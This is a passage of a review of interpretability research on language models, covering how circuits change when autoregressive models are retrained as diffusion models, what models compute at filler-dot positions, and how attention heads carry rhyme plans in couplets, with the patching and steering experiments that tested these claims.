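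In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared the diffusion models Dream and DiffuLLaMA with the autoregressive models they came from, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 2 respectively. For each task, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection between attention heads and feed-forward blocks mattered, and they called the 1,000 most important connections the circuit.

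Two of the four tasks are completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" and naming a year later than a given one. In both, the model can find the answer from the preceding text. The other two tasks, solving the number puzzle Countdown and filling in a phrase in the middle of a sentence, depend on the whole sequence.

The table shows roughly how many of the 1,000 connections each pair of models shares, and the average layer of the circuit before and after retraining. The shared connection counts are calculated from the published overlap scores.

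| Task | Qwen and Dream, shared | Qwen → Dream, layer | Llama and DiffuLLaMA, shared | Llama → DiffuLLaMA, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 320 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 160 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 100 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 60 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | 370 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining preserves the old circuits where they still suit the task and replaces them where the model needs the whole sequence. The change in depth supports this, since the circuits for Countdown and the missing phrase moved to much earlier layers in both pairs. The overlap supports it less well, because Dream shares more connections with Qwen on the missing phrase than on the names.

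For the names, removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other connections from the circuit left it at 92.4%. Kong and colleagues also report that Countdown accuracy collapsed when they removed the early connections.

The move to early layers is consistent with a model having to combine information from both sides of a gap. It does not show that the early layers prepare later words. Part of the change may also come from how the models generate text. Qwen uses only the preceding text, whereas the researchers measured Dream's Countdown circuits over 12 steps with a partly filled answer.

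Retraining also spread work over more components. A few heads in Qwen strongly favoured people's names in the task with John and Mary, whereas the important components in Dream were less specialized. Any single head's attention map is therefore likely to explain less of Dream's behaviour than of Qwen's.

### From useless dots to useful ones

Early results on filler tokens in autoregressive models were disappointing. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), Lanham and colleagues found no benefit in 2023 from replacing a model's written reasoning with dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) then showed that small transformers can learn to compute at dot positions, but only with training designed for it.

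Dots could help because each one gives the model another position at which to compute, but they add no layers. If the model computes a result in layer 30 at one dot, later dots can use it only from layer 31 on, whereas a word the model writes enters again at the first layer. Filler should therefore help more with work that a model can spread over several positions than with long chains of steps. The extra zeros in Wu and colleagues' multiplication experiment may have helped in the same way.

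By 2025, some large models benefited from filler without special training. According to Brauer and colleagues, Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that require combining three facts. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 leading models on three artificial reasoning tasks and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. The benefit varied with the model and the kind of filler. Further training gave a large Qwen model strong preferences among filler tokens but no lasting improvement from using them.

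Brauer and colleagues used two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, so they could examine the internal states as well as the answers. The models had to answer without written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with no filler and with the best or near-best amount of filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
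| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question did not help, which makes sense because those tokens cannot attend to the question. A Qwen model of similar size improved only slightly on the letter task and did not improve on addition.

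### What the dots contain

Without filler dots, the position that produces DeepSeek's answer gave 15.8% of its attention in layer 40 to the question. With dots, this fell to 3 or 4%, and the dots received 13% if there were ten of them and 18% if there were a hundred. The dots attended to the question and to earlier dots. It looks as if information passes from the question through the dots to the answer, but the same weights could occur if the dots were partly serving as attention sinks.

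To see what the dots held, Brauer and colleagues multiplied the internal states there by the model's final matrix and checked which numbers scored highest. For "the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon", the relevant numbers are 74, 6 and their sum, 80. Across many such questions, the first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

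To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers also paired questions that added the same given number to different facts. While the model answered one question, they replaced the keys and values at its dots with those from the other question's dots. The model could then draw on the text of the first question and the dots of the second.

With 100 dots, the second question's answer rose on average from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of 500 pairs. For the equations, the rank rose from 236 to 15. The model's answer changed in 35% of pairs but became the second question's answer in only 6%. The dots influence the answer, but the model can often still rely on the question.

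In a further test, on questions with two facts, swapping the 12 filler positions where the first number was most readable produced 93% of the effect of swapping all the filler. Swapping the remaining 41 positions had little effect. An attention sink would not contain a particular number at particular positions, so this is strong evidence that the model computes and stores intermediate results at the dots.

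Whether this amounts to planning depends on the definition. The information is present before the answer and affects it. But the dots seem to hold mainly the values needed to compute the answer, and the tokens between a stored number and the answer are dots whatever the number is, so none of them has to fit the answer. There is therefore no backward planning, as Maar and colleagues use the term. The same is true of Kimi K2.5, a later model that can write the filler itself. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% when it wrote 25 dots.

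### Testing a mask position for a plan

Researchers could apply the same kind of swap to a diffusion model. Suppose the model is given "Because of the rain, Mia" followed by three masks, and is likely to write "took an umbrella". In another run, with "sun" instead of "rain", it is likely to write "wore a hat". Before the model has filled in any masks, researchers could copy the third mask's keys and values from the "sun" run into the "rain" run and check whether "wore" becomes more likely at the first mask.

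If nothing changes between the two runs, a large attention weight on the third mask is no evidence of a plan. The mask could be an attention sink, or the model could be using it to estimate the number of masks. Both runs must have the same number of masks, so that a change in this estimate cannot cause a difference between them.

Even if "wore" does become more likely, the third mask might have copied only "sun" from the prompt. A more specific test would keep "rain" in the prompt and steer the third mask towards "raincoat". If the model had planned "umbrella" there, it should then favour "wore" at the first mask and "a" at the second. Steering the third mask towards another word that also fits "took an" should not change the model's choice at either of the first two masks.

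The swapped dots are the only result on masks and filler that comes close to this standard, and they show stored intermediate results but no effect on the words in between. The moving sinks and floating columns show where diffusion models put attention weight. Rulli and colleagues suggest reading the sinks at future positions with the model's final matrix, which would be a useful first step towards such a test.

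## Rhyming couplets and the attention heads that carry the rhyme

The first line of a rhyming couplet sets the sound that the second line must end with, so researchers know what kind of information a model would have to store if it planned the rhyme. They can change that information at one position, then check whether the second line ends differently and whether the words before the rhyme change to fit the new ending.

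### Candidate words at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

To find out, they built a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks from 30 million features and traced which features promoted which others. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn promoted "rabbit" at the end of that line.

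This trace describes the substitute, so the researchers also intervened on Haiku itself. They weakened the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", one position at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they did this at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" there also changed the middle of the line, which became "His hunger was a powerful habit". In the original line, the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like".

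The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended the line with the added word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, Haiku normally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added the line ended in "a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", but both lines lead naturally to the added word. One of the published successes ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", so the 70% figure may be slightly too high.

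These interventions are good evidence of both forward and backward planning, since the stored word affects both the end of the line and the words that lead to it. It is less clear how often Haiku plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their dictionary missed some features or because the model does not always plan. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, because the model's parameters are not public.

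The information about "it" must have reached the line break through attention. But Lindsey and colleagues copied the attention weights from the original run and treated them as fixed, so their method can trace what the heads carried but not why they attended where they did. In a different case, a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), a feature for antonyms seems to work by changing where heads attend, and they call this interaction "invisible to our current approach". The same limitation applies to the poem, though they do not identify a missing step of this kind there.

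### Rhyme information that most models do not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui looked for the same thing in 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word the model would write, on average eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words. In couplets, probes predicted the rhyming word much better from the last word of the first line and from the line break than from any position in the second line.

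The advantage of the line break over the first token of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In the other two families, it was clearly above zero in the largest models but not in those with up to 8 billion parameters.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models rely on this information. They took pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the internal state at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how many second lines rhymed with "fear". One of these was "and hoped that someone would appear".

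The table shows the percentage of lines that took on the new rhyme when they patched one position in all layers at once.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma 3 27B responded to a change at the line break. Its two figures add up to more than 100 because changing the last word in every layer also changes the information the line break receives from it.

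Patching one layer at a time showed where the information moves. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word had a large effect in early layers but a much smaller one from about layer 30. At the line break, the effect rose at the same depth and peaked at 63% in layer 33. Patching the comma between them had almost no effect in any layer. Ma and Rui call this a handoff from the last word to the line break. They found the same pattern in the largest model of each family when they used steering instead of patching.

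In Qwen and Llama, the comma and line break directly after the rhyme word form a single token. Information about the rhyme word can reach that token only through attention, so where the probes succeed, some heads must attend from it to the rhyme word. Patching shows that the information stored at the line break makes almost no difference to the rhyme, even though a map of those heads would look like evidence that the model stores its rhyme there.

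Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in prose between what probes can predict and what models use. They asked models to continue a children's story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, probes at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But when they replaced the whole state at that position with one from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

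### Finding five heads by weight and testing them by patching

Ma and Rui replaced the output of one head at a time at the line break in Gemma 3 27B and found that no single head had a measurable effect. Several heads might carry the rhyme together, but there are far too many combinations to test them all, so they used the attention map to choose which heads to test. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by their attention weight from the line break to the last word of the first line. The top three had weights of about 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, and a second group had weights between 0.35 and 0.55.

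They tested the highest-ranked heads in two ways. The simpler one replaced the heads' outputs at the line break with those from the "fear" run. The stricter one, path patching, isolates a single route through the network. It has two stages:

1. Run the model on the "fright" line, but replace the state at the last word with the state for "fear". Record what each chosen head now writes at the line break.
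2. Run the model on the unchanged "fright" line and insert the recorded outputs of the chosen heads at the line break.

In the second run, the last word still represents "fright", as does everything the other heads copy from it. The only information about "fear" is what the chosen heads carried from the last word to the line break. If the second line now rhymes with "fear", the information that produced the rhyme came through those heads.

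| What was replaced at the line break | Lines with the new rhyme |
|---|---|
| Outputs of the top one, two or three heads | almost none |
| Outputs of the top five heads | 46% |
| Top five heads, path patching | 57% |
| Top 15 heads, path patching | 32% |
| Random or control heads, path patching | 0% |
| The whole state in the best layer | 63% |

Replacing the whole state overwrites the contribution of every head and feed-forward block up to that layer, so its effect is a reference for judging the effect of a few heads. Path patching the five heads produced about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. Two of the heads are in layer 30 and three are in layer 28, which fits the depth of the handoff. Replacing the outputs of feed-forward blocks at the line break had no effect.

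The attention weights were useful for reducing a very large search to a short list. The heads at the top of the list turned out to carry the rhyme, and random heads did not. But the weights alone would have been misleading about how the model does it. Replacing the output of the head with a weight of 0.99 on the rhyme word changed nothing, and neither did replacing the top three together. Perhaps the remaining heads still supplied enough information about "fright" to outweigh the replaced ones. Or the fourth and fifth heads may matter most, despite their lower weights. Replacing only those two would help settle this.

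Because path patching changes the rhyme, the heads seem to pass on the sound of the last word and not just its meaning.

### How far the patching results reach

The experiment used five pairs of first lines, with 20 second lines sampled for each pair and condition. At the best layer, the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, with an average of 63% and a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. The estimate that five heads provide 90% of the effect is therefore rough. Path patching gave success rates between 44% and 57% for any number of heads from five to nine, so five may not be special. The stricter test also gave a higher rate than the simple one, which is odd but may be chance.

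The test concerns only the rhyme at the end of the line. The prompts already included the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and Ma and Rui did not measure whether the remaining words changed to suit the new rhyme. The five heads may deliver only a sound, which the model uses when it needs a rhyme. That would be a weaker form of planning than Haiku's, where the model held candidate words at the line break and they influenced the rest of the line.

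Ma and Rui also point out that an inserted state might have an effect even if the model would not normally use what it stores there. An experiment by Maar and colleagues on the same model makes this less likely. They blocked the model's attention to certain positions while it wrote the second line, rather than inserting anything. Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well when they blocked attention to either the last word or the line break, but it could not when they blocked both.

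When the model could not access the last word, it must have gotten the rhyme from somewhere else, most likely from what the line break normally stores. But the model could also rhyme without the line break, so the last word remains available as a second source. The handoff is the main route in an ordinary run, but the model does not depend on it entirely.

### Heads that bring the rhyme into the second line

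The five heads in Gemma 3 27B move information about the rhyme to the line break. Other heads must then retrieve it from there while the model writes the second line. Maar and colleagues identified two such heads in Gemma 2 9B, an older and smaller model that also uses the line break in this way.

They began by steering the model towards a different rhyme with the vector

steering vector = 1.5 × (average state for lines with the new rhyme − average state for lines with the old rhyme)

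which they added at the line break in layer 27. They then ran the model without steering and replaced only the outputs of the two heads with those from the steered run. They did this in the middle of the second line, at points where the two rhymes call for different words. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", for instance, the model had written "And stood for years, enduring" and preferred to go on with "every trick". With steering towards "-ain", it preferred "sun and rain".

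The table shows how much higher the model scored the first token of the new continuation than the first token of the old one. A negative number means the model still scored the old token higher.

| Old and new continuation | No change | Two heads replaced | Steering | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every trick / sun and rain | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| in vain / quite sick | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
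| where true joy … / bathed in golden … | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| day and the night / ages they sing | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

Just two of the network's heads thus accounted for most of the effect in all four examples, though in the last one the model still preferred the old continuation. Four couplets is a small sample, and the researchers looked for places where steering made a large difference. But the result shows more than a change of rhyme, because it links particular heads to the choice of words before the rhyme.

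Both of these heads keep the same attention pattern throughout the second line, attending to the last word of the first line and to the line break, so their attention maps would not have revealed where that choice happens. Their outputs make a significant difference only at some positions, usually towards the end of the line. Feed-forward blocks in layers 30 to 39 then turn the copied information into predictions of specific words.

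Hanna and Ameisen found a different arrangement in Qwen 3 models, which start the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that represent being close to a line's end become active. They seem to affect the queries of certain heads, which then attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Features at the end of the first line seem to make that position easy to find by affecting its keys.

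Several interventions support this account. When the researchers strengthened the near-the-end features early in the second line, models with more than 0.6 billion parameters produced a rhyme over two tokens sooner than usual. Sometimes the models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers weakened the same features, fewer than 20% of lines still rhymed correctly, although the researchers had chosen couplets that the models originally rhymed correctly. Weakening the features at the end of the first line had a similar effect.

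Hanna and Ameisen then changed the attention weights directly. They picked the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line had fallen most when they weakened the near-the-end features. This time they left the features alone and only moved these heads' attention from the end of the first line to the first token, the usual attention sink. Rhyming fell far below the original 100%, though it stayed 20 to 30 points higher than when they weakened the features.

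This experiment shows that where these heads attend matters for the rhyme, which neither an attention map nor replacing a head's whole output can show. It also offers an explanation of why the heads attend there, whereas the Haiku study had to take their attention as given. But the attention returns to the first line shortly before the rhyme, so the model seems to determine the sound it needs near the end of the line rather than plan the whole line in advance.

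### Which position, and which models

Studies of open models seem to disagree about how planning depends on size. Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as universal in language models from 1 billion parameters up. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that it emerges with scale and that planning several tokens ahead is still rare at 14 billion parameters. Ma and Rui found a causally active line break in only one of 14 models. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups intervened in different places.

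| Study | Position changed | Models in which the rhyme changed |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | last word of the first line | all 23 |
| Ma and Rui | last word of the first line | all but the smallest |
| Hanna and Ameisen | end of the first line, before the break | mainly Qwen 3 8B and 14B |
| Maar and colleagues | line break | a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | line break | Gemma 3 27B |

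The two studies that tested the line break agree on Gemma 3 27B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B. The line break matters in Gemma 2 9B but not in the larger Gemma 3 12B or Llama 3.1 70B, so size alone cannot explain why it matters in some models. Nobody has yet identified the difference in design or training that accounts for this.

An effect on the last word is also much weaker evidence of planning. "Fright" is already in the text, and any model that rhymes with it has to use it. Changing the model's internal state from "fright" to "fear" would change the rhyme even if the model attended to "fright" only when predicting the last word. The claim that small models plan therefore depends on whether the intervention also changes the words between "fright" and the rhyme.

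Maar and colleagues tested this by removing the couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then having the model complete the rest. If the model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" more often than it does lines written for other rhymes, the line's earlier words help set up its ending. All the models completed such lines with the intended rhyme more often than chance. They completed lines written under steering with the new rhyme about as often as they completed unsteered lines with the original one.

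Hanna and Ameisen used a harder test on Qwen 3 models. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another, which produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. They then removed the last word from the steered and original lines and steered the model towards the new rhyme in both cases. The new rhyme was about equally likely after either line, even though the steered lines differed from the originals early on in the larger models.

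The two results are compatible if the models adapt their lines to the rhyme only slightly. Comparing a line with chance can detect an effect that small. In the test on Qwen, the model still had the first line in its context and was strongly steered, and either could hide a small effect. On this evidence, small models adapt their lines to the rhyme to some degree, but there is little sign that they build the whole line around a chosen word.

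The models also seem to differ in what they store. When Maar and colleagues steered towards a particular word, "light" or "night", instead of a rhyme sound, they could change its probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Both models appear to represent the rhyme sound more strongly than the particular word.

Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the same line about the carrot that Haiku had completed. Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features for "habit" influenced the text only at the final step. Their test was designed to detect a stored word, so it could have missed a stored sound.

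Planning over shorter stretches may develop first. Hanna and Ameisen found that in a few of the larger Qwen models' couplets, features for a specific rhyme word were active shortly before the word appeared. Strengthening a feature for "night" in a children's story changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Here "in the" fits "night", but even in the 14-billion-parameter model, at most 10% of attempts produced coherent text that contained the word, with wording that fit it.

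### A shift in attention mistaken for a planning route

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to repeat the Haiku experiment on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one prompt, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth, "And found a hidden passage", stopped before the rhyme. Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and added one for "around", one position at a time. The probability of "around" stayed near zero at every position but one, where it jumped to 0.457.

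The first version of the paper, from April 2026, called this position the planning site, but it was the last token of the prompt, directly before the missing word. Adding a feature for "around" there and then seeing "around" as the next word does not show planning, because no words come between them for a plan to influence. A corrected version in July acknowledges the difference from Haiku and reports that later experiments found that the line break had no causal effect in either model. This agrees with what Ma and Rui found in small models.

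Jacopin also used attention weights to explain how the supposed plan reached the output, by comparing each head's weight from the output position to the planning site before and after the intervention. Among the 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B, the largest change was in a head in layer 21, where the weight fell from 0.316 to 0.270. In a head in layer 20, it rose from 0.107 to 0.134. Jacopin concluded that these heads route the planning decision to the output.

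The corrected version keeps this conclusion, but the measurements do not support it. Adding and suppressing features changes the internal states from which heads compute their queries and keys, so some attention weights will shift whether or not those heads carry the rhyme. The figures for each of the two feature dictionaries come from a single prompt. They are also for position 23, while the jump in the example above was at position 31, so the two measurements may not describe the same place.

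Jacopin presents the heads as filling the gap that Lindsey and colleagues had called invisible, but quotes their remark without the words that show it is about antonyms. Readers could easily think it is about the poem.

One could test the claim by repeating the intervention while holding the attention weights of the layer 21 head at their original values. If the intervention still made "around" just as likely, the shift in attention would be a side effect. If the word's probability fell sharply, the head would have a causal role in producing it. To provide evidence about planning, the experiment would also have to start at an earlier position, when the model still had several words to write.
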